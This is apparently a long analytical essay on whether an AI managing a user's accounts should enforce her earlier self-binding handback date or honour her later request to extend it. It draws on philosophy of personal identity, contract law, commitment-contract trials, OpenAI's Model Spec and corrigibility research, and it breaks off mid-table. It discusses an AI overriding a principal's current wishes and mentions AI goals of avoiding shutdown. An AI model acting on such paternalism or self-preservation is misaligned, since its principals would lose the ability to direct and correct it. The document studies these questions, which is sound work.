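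Hobbes's argument implies that the husband can release his wife from her promise, because he is the man she made it to. Parfit thought that she might reasonably disagree, on the grounds that the young man she promised is no longer there to release her and his middle-aged successor cannot do so on his behalf. *Parfit and the Russians* explains that the case illustrates how Parfit's theory of personal identity would change our idea of promising.

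Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, argued that being the same person over time consists in physical and psychological continuity, with no deeper fact behind it. On this view, if the connections between someone's earlier and later selves are weak, the earlier self's commitments bind the later one less. The middle-aged Russian therefore owes little to his youthful ideals, but his wife still has to keep her promise because she made it herself.

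If Anna's AI is in the wife's position, it might have to hold her to a date that she herself is free to disregard. But Anna does not become a different person in two months. Converted Anna has the same memories, firm and friends, and she never said in January that caring about her ledgers was essential to who she is. Tired Anna is clearly the same person who gave the instruction, so she can withdraw it.

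The Russian case also has its own problem, because the young man does not yet own the estates. If the man who inherits them is someone else, the young man has given away another person's land. If he is the same man, he can release his wife from her promise. Parfit could answer that identity comes in degrees, so the heir is close enough to the young man to be bound by the document but not close enough to cancel it. That is possible, but the degree of closeness seems chosen to fit the conclusion.

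### Dworkin's happy patient

Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, defended the authority of earlier decisions while treating the person as one self throughout. In *Life's Dominion* (1993) he discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy. She enjoyed painting, though she painted much the same picture each time, and reading, though she opened the book at random. Dworkin imagined that years earlier she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. He argued that her doctors should follow it to respect what he called her precedent autonomy. In his view, Margo still has an interest in pleasant experiences, but she once had convictions about what would make her life as a whole good, and she can no longer form or revise them.

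However, Dworkin's argument does not apply to Anna. On his view, an earlier decision stays in force until someone capable of autonomy replaces it, and all three Annas are capable of autonomy.

Dworkin's critics give her more support. Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that people who write such documents often know little about the condition they are writing for, and that many take life as it comes rather than trying to make it a coherent story. January Anna was also guessing about a month she had not lived through. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, even if they can't work out how to get them, and that carers should follow those values. Jaworska distinguishes valuing something from merely wanting it. If you value something, you think it would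 be a mistake to stop caring about it, and some of your self-respect depends on it.

This could help the AI tell whether Anna is just tired or her views have changed. If she is just tired, she may well be embarrassed by her own message, but she will stand by it if her views have changed.

*Life's Dominion* treats capacity as something a person either has or lacks. *Ulysses Contracts in psychiatric care* (2019) suggests that competence comes in degrees, so a patient's earlier decision may deserve preference even if she passes the usual test for competence both times. The argument is about people with severe episodic illness who have relapsed before. It would be too broad if it covered Anna, because anyone's decision on a bad day would then have to give way to one made on a better day. It also isn't obvious that January, with a launch to prepare, was Anna's better day.

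### Values that survive until March

Franklin-Hall asks why Anna's will on 1 March should lack the authority that it had in January. The condition he proposes depends on values instead of dates, and the reasoning behind it can be set out in four steps:

1. Other people should respect Anna's decisions about her own affairs because those decisions express what she values.
2. What she says at a particular moment can express her values badly.
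3. If the AI restrains Anna on 1 March, it restrains her as she is then, so only values she still has on that day can justify it.
4. Her January decision therefore outranks her March one only in so far as it better expresses the values she still has in March.

The second step has a long history in philosophy. Gary Watson's "Free Agency" (1975), which Franklin-Hall cites, distinguishes what people value from what merely moves them. In one example, a squash player suffering a humiliating defeat wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, though he sees nothing good in doing so.

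Franklin-Hall differs from Parfit at the third step. By middle age the Russian has lost his socialist ideals, so those ideals can no longer justify holding him to the document. His wife would have to find some other value that he has kept, perhaps a dislike of living off other people's work, and argue that the document expresses it.

A defender of the later decision will object to the first step. We often respect people's choices because they are theirs, not because they express anything deep. *Protecting autonomy as authenticity using Ulysses contracts* (2005) describes this as a choice between two ideas of autonomy, sovereignty (governing yourself) and authenticity (roughly, being true to what you stand for). It concludes that Ulysses contracts in psychiatry serve authenticity. Someone who cares more about sovereignty can accept that and still think tired Anna should get her week.

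If the first step holds, it gives sensible results in all three cases. Tired Anna still thinks she should know where the money goes, and her January decision expresses this better than her message does. Informed Anna has the same values, but the date in the January decision no longer serves them well. Converted Anna no longer holds the value that was the reason for the date. Even for tired Anna, though, the January decision has authority "only insofar as" the condition holds, and it doesn't follow that the AI should be the one to enforce it.

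It is unclear who could apply this test. Anna knows her values best, but on 1 March she is also the person who wants the extension, and if she is tired she could persuade herself in a minute or two that her priorities have shifted. The AI has two months of her messages and no bookkeeping of its own to avoid, but it has to infer her values largely from what she says and does, and it may not be able to tell whether her latest message is a lapse from those values or a sign that they have changed. A business partner who has known her for years might do better, unless the partner would have to help with the books. In August, Anna could look back and judge which decision was truer to her, but that is too late to help, and six months away from the accounts may have changed what she cares about.

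Anna could make this easier to judge by writing down in January why the date matters. If she wrote that she wants to understand her own cash flow, a March message saying she no longer cares about that would at least be a claim about her values, while a message saying she is exhausted would not. Some cases would still be unclear, because Anna may value both control of her firm and the success of her launch, and have based her January decision on one and her March decision on the other.

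### Weighing selves and keeping plans

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group. He recommends the option with the highest weighted average of the values they give it, rather than letting one self decide for the others. Future selves may count for more if you have more in common with them, and past selves can have a claim on you if you benefited from sacrifices they made.

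Suppose that January Anna rates an on-time handover at 10 and a late one at 4. Tired Anna in March rates them at 5 and 8, and year-end Anna, who has to face the auditor, rates them at 9 and 2. If their ratings are weighted 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, being on time scores 6.7 and being late scores 5.8. January Anna hardly affects this result, because if she is left out and the other two weights stay in proportion, being on time still wins by 6.3 to 6.0. Someone who enforces the January date would therefore be acting for year-end Anna. Converted Anna's new priorities may last until year-end. If year-end Anna also rates the options at 5 and 8, being late wins easily.

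All of this depends on the weights. Pettigrew gives the person who is choosing a good deal of freedom to set them, and on 1 March that person is Anna.

Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, argues that plans matter in their own right. A plan settles a question so that we don't have to keep reopening it, and we build other plans around it. Governing your own life therefore requires choices that fit together over time as well as being reasonable individually. Bratman borrows an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a young man must either stay with his mother or fight with the Free French. The values behind the two options are not comparable, so either choice would be reasonable. But if he decides to stay and then switches without having learned anything new, he governs his life less well than if he had kept to his first decision.

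New information changes this. A law student with good reason to switch from criminal law to tort law can still keep her larger plan to earn a degree, and refusing to switch would be stubborn. Informed Anna can likewise move the date and keep her larger plan of running the firm herself. Tired Anna can also say she is keeping that plan after one request, but the claim sounds less convincing after 26 requests.

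Bratman first argues that continuity matters in itself because plans are meant to settle questions. He admits that a critic could reply that a plan settles a question only while the person still thinks the case for it is strong. He also compares one person over time to several people acting together, who each intend to succeed partly through the others' intentions and fit their own part to everyone else's. Similarly, January Anna intends her March self to carry out the plan, and if March Anna does, she fills in the details that January Anna left open. Bratman does not call this a bargain, because January Anna is no longer around to respond if March Anna breaks it.

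That gives Anna a reason to keep to her date, but not obviously a reason for the AI to hold her to it. Bratman says that Ulysses at the mast manages himself successfully without governing himself, since the ropes block his self-governance while the Sirens are calling. An AI that hands back the accounts restricts Anna much less than the ropes restricted Ulysses, because she can then do what she likes with the accounts, including paying someone else to keep them. Still, if she takes them back only because the AI refused to go on keeping them, it is hard to say that she is sticking to her plan.

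In *Reviving Ulysses contracts*, Spellecy (2003) is more hopeful about enforcement by others. He argues that if we understand how people use such contracts to plan for the future, we can answer, at least in some cases, the charge that holding a competent patient to her earlier request is paternalistic.

In earlier work, Bratman had also proposed a no-regret condition, which concerns how the person will look back on having kept to the plan. Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, develops this idea of a third point of view. Besides the Anna who plans and the Anna who acts, there is a later Anna who looks back on how the two are related, and Anna seeks unity with this later self when she commits herself. Hinchman thinks that Bratman's condition fails as it stands and that the real issue is whether you can trust yourself. Tired Anna has no particular reason to distrust what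 she decided in January, but informed Anna has reason to distrust it, at least about the date.

### Clauses that forbid their own change

Anna might try to avoid this argument by adding a rule in January that she can change the date only in a signed letter. If she then tries to change it with a one-line message on 1 March, does the message override the rule as well as the date? Courts have long struggled with the same question, because business contracts often say that the parties can change them only in writing.

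In *Beatty v. Guggenheim Exploration Co.* (1919), a New York Court of Appeals case, an employer had sent a man to the Yukon to investigate mining claims. His contract barred him from taking an interest in similar businesses and said that only a signed document could waive this. He bought a share in some related claims with the spoken consent of the company's president and general manager, but the company later tried to take his profits. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the consent protected him, because the parties to a contract can change a clause that restricts changes just as they can change any other clause.

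Almost a century later, the UK Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Rock Advertising Limited v MWB Business Exchange Centres Limited* (2018). Rock rented offices in London from MWB and owed more than £12,000 in fees. In February 2012 its director proposed a later payment schedule and discussed it by phone with an MWB credit controller. The trial judge found that she had agreed to it, but her boss rejected the proposal and MWB locked Rock out. The Supreme Court held that the phone agreement had no effect because the contract required any change to be in writing and signed for both sides.

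The Court of Appeal had thought that freedom of contract favoured Rock. Lord Sumption replied that nearly all contracts restrict what people may do later, and that stopping them from choosing how to make changes would be a greater offence against their freedom. He also denied that such a clause contradicts itself, because the two companies had agreed that deals made by phone would be invalid, not that they were forbidden to make them. He pointed out that an international convention on sales, ratified by 89 states, lets people make a contract in any form but still enforces a clause requiring changes to be in writing. The convention makes an exception if one side has led the other to rely on an informal change.

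Lord Briggs reached the same result on narrower grounds. He thought people can drop a writing clause orally, but normally only if they say they are dropping it. According to Building Law Monthly's *No oral modification clauses in Singapore*, the Singapore Court of Appeal provisionally favoured a looser test in 2021, which asks whether the parties would necessarily have agreed to depart from the clause if they had thought about it. Tan and Wong, in *“No Oral Modification” Clauses in the Singapore Court of Appeal*, note that the court did not need to decide this, because the parties had allegedly cancelled their contract rather than modified it.

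For Cardozo, Anna's message would cancel both the letter rule and the date. For Sumption, the message would have no effect until she wrote the letter. Briggs would want her to mention the rule and withdraw it. Under the Singapore test, Anna, being tired, would probably have dropped the rule if she had thought of it, so the rule would fail in the case it was meant for.

A contract has two parties, though, and as Briggs points out, either can insist on the writing clause for as long as it likes. MWB wanted its clause enforced. Anna made her rule alone, so she needs nobody else's agreement to drop it. Sumption's rule in the UK decision is still useful to her because it lets people change whatever they like, provided they do it in the form they chose. All three Annas can have their extension if they write a letter, though the effort of writing might lead tired Anna to do the ledgers instead.

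### Where the theories agree about Anna

| Which decision has authority? | Tired Anna | Informed Anna | Converted Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbes and Bagchi | March | March | March |
| Parfit | March | March | January, but only if she has become almost a different person |
| Dworkin | March | March | March |
| Franklin-Hall | January | March | March |
| Pettigrew | Depends on the weights | March | Probably March |
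| Bratman | January, though she should keep to it herself | March | March |

Every theory supports granting informed Anna's request to postpone, so none supports an AI that refuses every such request, whatever the reason. Converted Anna also has a strong case, since even Parfit's argument against her would require a far greater change than two months are likely to bring.

The main disagreement is over tired Anna. If a decision has authority simply because it is hers, she gets her extra week. If it has authority because it expresses what she cares about, her January decision has the better claim. The second view seems closer to the truth for someone who would wince at her own message. But the January decision's claim is modest on 1 March, when she will lose only two hours by waiting another week. By the tenth request the loss is more serious, and the AI has more evidence about her, but that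 evidence is ambiguous. Ten requests in a row could mean that Anna is procrastinating, or that at some point she stopped wanting the accounts back.

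## What trials of commitment contracts found

The case for holding tired Anna to 1 March depends on her January decision having been a good one, and it may not have been. Economists have run trials of commitment contracts, in which people agree to lose money, or access to their money, unless they do what they planned. The trials show how often people who restrict themselves get what they wanted, and some also show how often the restriction was a mistake.

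### Good averages, frequent failures

Three of the trials took place in the southern Philippines. For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a rural bank that offered some of its clients a locked savings account. Each client chose a date or a savings total and could not withdraw money until reaching it. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one and required no deposits after the first.

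In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) had the same bank offer smokers a harsher contract. Smokers paid into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed lost all of it to charity. The average client had deposited about 550 pesos ($11) by the end, roughly the price of six months of cigarettes.

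In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) tested a contract that also required people to make regular deposits. Low-income savers at another bank chose a savings goal, a schedule of instalments and a penalty of at least 150 pesos. If they fell three instalments behind, the bank closed the account and gave the penalty to charity. Most penalties were about a day's wage.

In all three trials, researchers randomly chose whom to offer a contract, so they could measure the offer's effect by comparing everyone who received it, including those who did not sign, with people who did not receive it.

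| Trial | Signed up | Average effect of the offer | Fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashraf and colleagues: locked account | 202 of 710 (28%) | 411 pesos ($8) more in the bank after a year | Half paid in nothing after the first deposit |
| Giné and colleagues: smokers' deposit | 83 of 781 (11%) | 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass a surprise nicotine test after a year | 54 of 83 (65%) failed the six-month test |
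| John: instalments | 114 of 423 (27%) | 429 pesos ($10) more in the bank by the goal date | 63 of 114 (55%) defaulted |

The average results favour commitment, though two of them are weaker than they appear. Ashraf and colleagues also sent marketers to encourage a separate group of clients to save in their ordinary accounts. Compared with those visits, the locked account made clients more likely to save something extra, but it did not raise average balances by a statistically significant amount.

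In the smoking trial, 21 of the people who signed a contract passed the surprise test after a year, which is 2.7 per cent of the 781 who received the offer. Even if none of the 21 would have quit on their own, they would explain only 2.7 points of the 3.4-point effect. The rest may be chance, or the offer may have prompted some people to quit without signing.

Falling short of a commitment isn't always a loss. Several smokers who failed the test said they had cut down, and those who failed had deposited about a quarter as much money as those who passed. But of the 62 savers who locked their money until they reached a target amount, only six had reached it after a year. By contrast, when 110 of the fixed-date accounts matured, the owners of 109 left the money in for another term. They may have liked the lock or just had no better use for the money at the time.

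The effects can also fade once the contract ends. Of the 29 smokers who passed at six months, 15 did not pass again at twelve. One woman told the researchers that fear of losing her savings had kept her off cigarettes, but that she later relapsed. *Physical activity after commitment lotteries* reports a similar decline among overweight employees who could claim lottery prizes only if they had met their gym goals. Attendance in the most successful group fell after the lotteries stopped, though it stayed above the control group's. Fading effects matter less for Anna, who has to take her accounts back only once.

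### Bad luck or a bad choice

Someone who defaults on a savings contract may have made a sensible plan and then lost her job. John tested whether such bad luck explained the defaults by looking at when people stopped paying. Illness and floods can come in any week, so if they had caused the defaults, people would have dropped out at a fairly steady rate. Instead, 35 of the 63 defaulters paid nothing after the opening deposit. In a later survey, people in the area reported emergencies at a rate of about 2.8 per cent a week, which would have stopped roughly three of the 114 clients in the first week.

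John thinks many clients chose penalties too small to change their behaviour. Four in five picked the lowest penalty the bank allowed. To see whether self-knowledge mattered, John asked people before the offer how they would ideally spread ten free restaurant meals over two years, and how many they would be tempted to use in the first year. Among people whose answers to other questions showed present bias, those who reported more temptation were less likely to sign up. Those who did sign chose higher penalties and were less likely to default.

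The measure of present bias behind this result is rough. It came from asking people to choose between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later. When the smaller sum was available at once, 17 per cent of people became less patient, as present bias predicts, but 19 per cent became more patient. John also discusses other possible causes of the defaults, including persuasive marketers and conflict within households. Still, their timing is hard to explain unless many people were wrong about something when they signed.

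According to John, the clients who defaulted had misjudged what it would take to make them pay in every week, not the value of saving. They presumably wanted the school fees or the new roof just as much as the clients who finished their plans, two thirds of whom applied for another contract.

Such misjudgements seem to be common. In John's review of earlier studies, success rates were often well below half, and only 20 per cent of people who bet money on losing weight won. The main exception was a study by Kaur and colleagues, in which the stakes were large and workers set cautious targets. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Do You Know Your Future Self?* (2022) reports that those workers met their targets 97 per cent of the time. They seem to have used the contracts to stop themselves going home early rather than to achieve more than usual.

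### People who signed up for opposite goals

A trial at a gym in the American Midwest suggests that some people sign commitment contracts they don't need. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, recruited 1,248 members and offered them a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The second option only adds a condition, so the only good reason to choose it is to put pressure on oneself. 49 per cent of members chose it. The figure was 64 per cent for a target of 8 visits and 32 per cent for 16.

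The researchers then offered the reverse, $80 for certain or $80 only if the member went to the gym no more than 11 times. Between 27 and 34 per cent took a contract to go less often, depending on the threshold. Such a contract might make sense for someone who exercises too much, but nobody can need both kinds. Nearly half of the people who signed up to go more often also signed up to go less often at the same threshold.

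Misreading doesn't seem to explain this. Members who expected to make many visits thought they were more likely to meet the "more visits" condition and less likely to meet the "fewer visits" one, so they understood the difference. Fewer than 2 per cent failed a basic check by preferring nothing to a sum of money, and 95 per cent answered two arithmetic questions correctly. Carrera and colleagues suggest that some people misjudge what such a contract is worth to them, and that others like to say yes to an offer or assume a researcher wouldn't propose something useless.

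Random mistakes of this sort do not cancel out when the choice is yes or no. Suppose that 5 per cent of people want a contract and everyone has a 10 per cent chance of choosing wrongly. Then 4.5 per cent of people sign because they want the contract and 9.5 per cent sign by mistake. Take-up is 14 per cent, and about two thirds of those who sign do not want the contract.

### Telling present bias from confusion

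Because take-up is a poor guide to members' awareness of their own present bias, Carrera and colleagues measured that awareness differently. They asked each member how often she expected to go to the gym if she were paid various amounts per visit, from nothing to $12, and how much money she would give up to have each payment scheme.

Suppose a member expects to go 11 times at $2 a visit and 13 times at $3. The extra dollar brings her $11 for the visits she would make anyway. If she trusts her own choices, the two additional visits are ones that were not quite worth it at $2 and are worth it at $3, so on average each gains her about 50 cents. The better scheme is then worth $12 more to her. If she would pay $14 more for it, she is paying the other $2 for the push to go to the gym. The researchers call this amount the behaviour change premium. In general, for an increase of Δ in the payment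 p,

premium = [w(p + Δ) − w(p)]/Δ − [a(p + Δ) + a(p)]/2

where w is what she would pay for the scheme and a is the number of visits she expects to make under it. A person who foresees no present bias in herself should have a premium of zero. Individual answers are noisy, but some people overstate the value and others understate it, so the average across members is still informative.

The average premium was $2.01 for each extra dollar per visit. Leaving out the first dollar lowers it to $1.20, which is the safer figure because people seemed to like having any incentive. Without that first dollar, the premium was close to zero among members who expected the payment not to change their visits, as it should be. Members therefore knew to some extent that they would go less often than they wanted to, but this awareness barely predicted who signed a commitment contract.

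In the later rounds of the trial, the researchers also showed a random half of the participants a graph of their past visits and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their future attendance by about one visit a week. This information raised the average premium by $1.36 and reduced sign-ups for the "more visits" contracts by 8 percentage points. People who know that they may well miss a target see a contract that charges them $80 for missing it as a bad deal.

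Other evidence about who signs up is mixed. In the locked-account trial, women whose answers to questions about money showed present bias were about 16 percentage points more likely to open an account, but there was no clear difference among men. The questions measured present bias, not whether people were aware of it.

### Whether signing left people better off

The gym contracts increased attendance. In the last round, a random draw decided which members faced the 12-visit condition, regardless of what they had chosen. The condition added 3.5 visits among members who had wanted the contract and 4.0 among those who had not, so wanting the contract did not predict a larger response to it.

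To estimate whether members gained from the contracts, Carrera and colleagues fitted the β-δ model to members' expected and actual visits. They put the average β at 0.55, the β that members believed they had at 0.84, and the later benefit of each visit at $9.66. On these estimates, the people who signed were worse off by an average of $7.91 for the 8-visit contract, $18.69 for 12 visits and $10.51 for 16 visits.

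Part of the loss came from people who missed the target and went without the $80, as 35 per cent of those who took the 12-visit contract did. The rest came from bad timing, because a monthly target lets people put off their visits and then cram them into the last days. A flat payment for every visit, offered to all members, would have produced the same increase in exercise more efficiently. Society still gained slightly from the contracts, since someone else could use the forfeited money.

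These dollar figures depend on the model, including its assumption that members make no errors in valuing the incentives once the four weeks begin. The money at stake was also the researchers', not the members'. Carrera and colleagues (2021) still conclude in the published version that offering the contracts made consumers worse off. FORRT's entry on *Who Chooses Commitment?* lists a 2024 reproduction by Brodeur that confirmed the main results. That makes a calculation error unlikely, but it doesn't show whether people at other gyms, or people with ledgers to do, would behave the same way.

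### Tedious work

Taking back control of a firm's accounts is more like a dull task than a trip to the gym. In the usual experiment on effort, people decide a week or more ahead how much tedious work they will do on a given date, then decide again when the date comes. If they then choose to do less, they show present bias. Laibson takes his figure of 0.93 from an experiment of this kind by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger. Augenblick and Rabin also asked students to predict how much they would do. Researchers can estimate both β and people's beliefs about it from how much work the students wanted to do, expected to do and did.

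Coutts and Toussaert (2025), in *Beliefs about Choice Reversals*, note that several experiments of this type have found substantial, and in some cases almost complete, naivety. But they suspect that the standard question exaggerates it. Someone might predict that she will do 50 screens of work because that is the most likely outcome, even though she gives it only a 40 per cent chance and expects to do less otherwise. Her prediction looks naive although she knows she may well do less. Anna's "next week" could likewise be her best guess rather than a firm belief.

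In their own experiment, the researchers ask people for the probability of each possible amount of work. They also let people pay a penny for each option they want to add to or remove from their later choices. The researchers planned to recruit 1,000 people in Britain, but their April 2025 plan reports only a pilot with 58 participants, so the doubt about earlier studies remains unresolved for now.

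Estimates of β therefore run from 0.55 at the gym to 0.93 for tedious tasks. With a β of 0.93, Anna does the ten-hour handover on time. If she had the gym members' β of 0.55 and their belief that it was 0.84, she would keep postponing the handover even if she lost 8 hours for each week of delay, each time expecting to do it the following week. An AI can't tell from these studies which β its principal has.

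Experiments on effort also give reasons not to assume that people who restrict their later choices are admitting weakness. Carrera and colleagues point out that in the study by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, many people who would restrict their later choices for free no longer wanted to when they had to pay a small amount. In *Conquering the inner couch potato*, a laboratory study, people often committed themselves in advance to the more demanding option, and the commitment worked. But a wish to increase their motivation explained their choices better than an expectation that their willpower would fail.

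### What a return date tells the AI

Anna's handback instruction is good evidence that in January she wanted her accounts back in March, but much weaker evidence that she correctly judged what she would be like by then. The gym members expected to go 11.5 times in four weeks without being paid to go, and went 7.2 times, although they had plenty of past visits to learn from. Anna may never have taken her accounts back from an AI before.

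How she gave the instruction also matters. If she clicked yes when a set-up screen asked whether the AI should ignore later requests for more time, the gym results suggest she might have clicked yes to the opposite question too. The AI could put more trust in a sentence she wrote herself, or in a restriction she gave something up for.

The failure rates in these trials cannot be used to estimate how often an AI would be wrong to enforce a date. A saver or smoker who changed her mind could usually give up the money and do as she liked, but if the AI hands back the accounts and refuses to go on, Anna cannot pay it to continue for another week. That solves the problem John found of people choosing restraints too weak to work, but it also leaves no way out for someone who chose the wrong date.

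Banks and researchers enforced the contracts in these studies, and none of the studies tested an AI in that role. The enforcers mostly applied fixed terms without having to judge a client's reasons. Both savings trials let clients leave early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move away from the area. No client in either trial used these exceptions in the first six months, even though 45 per cent of the people in John's survey reported an emergency over a similar period.

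## How AI systems rank an earlier instruction against a later one

A bank with a locked savings account only has to apply the terms the client signed, but on 1 March Anna's AI has two instructions from the same person and needs a rule for choosing between them. Some AI companies now publish their rules. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec and trains its models to follow it.

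OpenAI released the newest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The accompanying announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, argues that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking of instructions "fundamentally unchanged".

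### Anna as user and Anna as developer

OpenAI (2025) set out that ranking in the October 2025 version of the Spec. It has five levels:

1. Root rules, which come only from the Spec and which nobody can override.
2. System rules, which OpenAI sets and can vary between products.
3. Developer instructions, from whoever builds an application on the model.
4. User instructions, from whoever uses the application.
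5. Guidelines, which are defaults that give way even to a hint from the context.

An instruction from a higher level beats one from a lower level. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one wins.

If Anna uses an ordinary chat assistant, she gave both of her instructions as a user, so the AI should carry on for another week. She can't prevent this by adding in January that the AI must ignore any later request for more time, because that clause is also a user instruction, and her March message contradicts it just as it contradicts the date. OpenAI has in effect sided with Judge Cardozo on clauses that forbid their own change. The March message overrides only the instructions it contradicts, so if she also told the AI in January never to pay an invoice above £5,000 without asking, that limit still applies.

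Anna can bind herself more firmly if she builds her own assistant with OpenAI's API. She can put the handback rule in a developer message and then talk to the assistant as a user. OpenAI treats the two kinds of message alike unless a conversation contains both, in which case the developer's message takes priority. The assistant can't tell whether the developer and the user are the same person.

OpenAI illustrates this ranking with a mathematics tutor. The developer tells the assistant to give a ninth-grade algebra student hints, but never the full solution. The student, working on a word problem about the dimensions of a garden, tells the assistant to ignore all previous instructions and solve it. The assistant should instead suggest writing the problem as an equation, and ask whether the student has any idea how to do that.

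Like tired Anna, the student wants someone else to do a dull job that the student was meant to do. But the student did not write the tutor's rules and can't change them, whereas Anna can open her developer message and delete the date. The small effort of doing so may be enough to stop her. On 1 March she puts the burden of acting at 10 hours and the burden of waiting a week at 9.6 hours, so she will edit the message only if it takes her less than 24 minutes, and someone who built the assistant herself could probably do it in two minutes.

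Most owners of small firms would buy an assistant, so the supplier would be the developer. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the same division of roles in the new version, with developers directing applications within OpenAI's boundaries and users directing the model's work within the limits that OpenAI and the developers set. Anna could then bind herself only if the supplier had provided a setting for it.

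### A time limit that one word can renew

The October 2025 version has a separate rule for assistants that work on their own for a while. The assistant and the user must share a clear understanding of which goals it may pursue, what it may spend and access, and when it must stop and ask. OpenAI calls this a scope of autonomy. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant first asks whether a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to finish the bookings sounds right.

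Every scope must include a shutdown timer. When the time runs out, the assistant stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. This is a root rule, so Anna could not have waived it in January. She could have asked for ten years, though, because OpenAI did not set a maximum length. The assistant must also keep strictly to the scope unless the original user or developer approves a change, even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. If the limit is 1 March, the AI cannot decide on its own to carry on for another week, even if it notices that Anna is busy.

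If Anna does nothing, the timer ends the arrangement, whereas without it the AI would stay in charge of the accounts. That would help if she had forgotten the date, but she remembers it even when she is tired. Saying yes takes her a second and saves her ten hours of work that day. OpenAI warns that people could learn to approve everything automatically if a scope requires too many trivial confirmations. By the 26th week, Anna's yes would probably be very weak evidence of what she wants.

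Stopping is also different from handing back control. If the AI just stops working at midnight, Anna is left with unpaid suppliers and two months of ledgers she has never read. Under the same version of the Spec, an assistant that is about to do something irreversible should prepare for a sudden shutdown, for instance by backing up its work and documenting what it did and how to undo it. An AI that kept such records from January could help Anna more than the timer does, by shortening the time she needs to take back control. With a β of 0.8 and 2 hours lost for each week of delay, she would act on time if taking back control needed less than 8 hours instead of 10.

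That advice is part of OpenAI's rule on side effects, which OpenAI has since weakened. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 version moves the rule from the root level to the user level, so a user can now explicitly switch it off. He also reports an assessment from the AI model Claude Opus that the change makes no functional difference, given what users could already do, but he is still sorry to see it.

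### Pushing back without overruling

The AI can follow Anna's latest message and still question it. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI compares the assistant to a conscientious employee who doesn't agree to everything. It may politely push back when a request seems to go against the user's interests, but should respect the user's final decision. The AI could remind Anna what she wrote in January and ask whether she still wants the extra week. If she says yes, it carries on.

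OpenAI explains this in more detail in the 2026 version. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, it warns against a model that merely seeks immediate approval and against one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model should consider how users might respond if they saw consequences they had overlooked or thought more carefully. For example, it can point out that a user might regret sending an angry email. But if it predicts that the user will come round to a different choice, it should not act as though the user had already made that choice.

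By the tenth request, the AI might predict with some confidence that Anna will regret the delay at year-end. It can show her that this request would bring the total she has added to 20 hours, but it cannot refuse her because of that prediction. The passage about predictions gives no reason to ignore her January instruction, which was a decision she actually made. The AI sets that instruction aside only because her March message came later.

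Under the new rules on memory in OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should not turn a one-off request into a lasting preference unless the user says so, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals. If Anna asks for one more week, the AI should not conclude that she is happy for it to keep the books indefinitely. Preferences that a model infers from context must never override explicit instructions at the same level or above. A suspicion that Anna is procrastinating is such an inference, so her message outweighs it.

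When something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent pays invoices automatically but checks with the user if the payee's bank details have changed. The message "Can you keep going?" is also worth checking, since Anna may mean until Friday and the AI may read it as until further notice.

The October 2025 version also barred the assistant from adopting goals of its own, including earning revenue for an AI provider, avoiding shutdown and enforcing morality. An AI that followed this would not encourage Anna to extend the arrangement to keep her as a customer, or hold her to 1 March because it disapproves of procrastination.

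### Why the present should outrank the past

The reason a later instruction should override an earlier one matters, because it might not apply when the principal asked in advance for the later one to be ignored. Researchers have discussed this question in work on corrigibility. A corrigible AI leaves its principal able to correct it and shut it down. In CAST, a series of essays about AI designed to be corrigible above all else, AI safety researcher Max Harms wrote that such an AI should respect its principal's earlier instructions but follow the later one when they conflict. He left open why the later instruction should take priority.

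Suppose someone tells an AI on Monday to buy apples every week, then on Tuesday tells it to buy oranges instead. The AI should clearly buy oranges, but the reason is hard to explain.

An AI that obeyed only its principal as she is at this instant would never act, because every command takes some time to arrive. It could assume that she still stands by any instruction she has not withdrawn, but it would then be acting on a guess about her wishes. Listening to her is only one way to improve that guess, and an AI that cared only about guessing correctly might prefer to dissect her brain.

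A person's greater knowledge is not a good enough reason to rank her later instruction above her earlier one. People usually know more as time passes, but they also forget things. A student may know less in August than she did in June, and her AI should still follow what she says in August. The same reasoning would also let an AI refuse almost any request, because the person will probably know more next year and might then want something else.

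A narrower version is that the shopper can know on Tuesday what she ordered on Monday, but could not know on Monday what she would order on Tuesday, so she can revise her earlier order in light of her reasons for it. But the AI should buy oranges even if she has forgotten those reasons. And in a Ulysses contract, the earlier person did foresee the later command. If Anna wrote in January that she would ask for another week and blame the launch, she knew a good deal about her March message.

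The present principal can also answer questions. January Anna could leave the AI a note, but it wouldn't cover questions she did not anticipate, such as whether the date still holds if the bookkeeper resigns. This is a good reason to listen to informed Anna, but a weaker reason to listen to tired Anna, because the note already covers any question her message raises.

None of these explanations is complete, and lawyers have similar trouble justifying the rule that a later law repeals an earlier one. A more productive question is which ways of ranking commands leave the principal able to correct the AI. There are at least five to compare, and they lead to very different results for Anna.

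| Kind of agent | How it ranks commands | What happens on 1 March | Is it corrigible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Each command outranks all earlier ones | Anna gets her extra week | Yes |
| Delayed, here by a week | Each command outranks earlier ones, but only after a wait | Anna gets her accounts back, and her request takes effect on 8 March | Yes, unless the wait is extreme |
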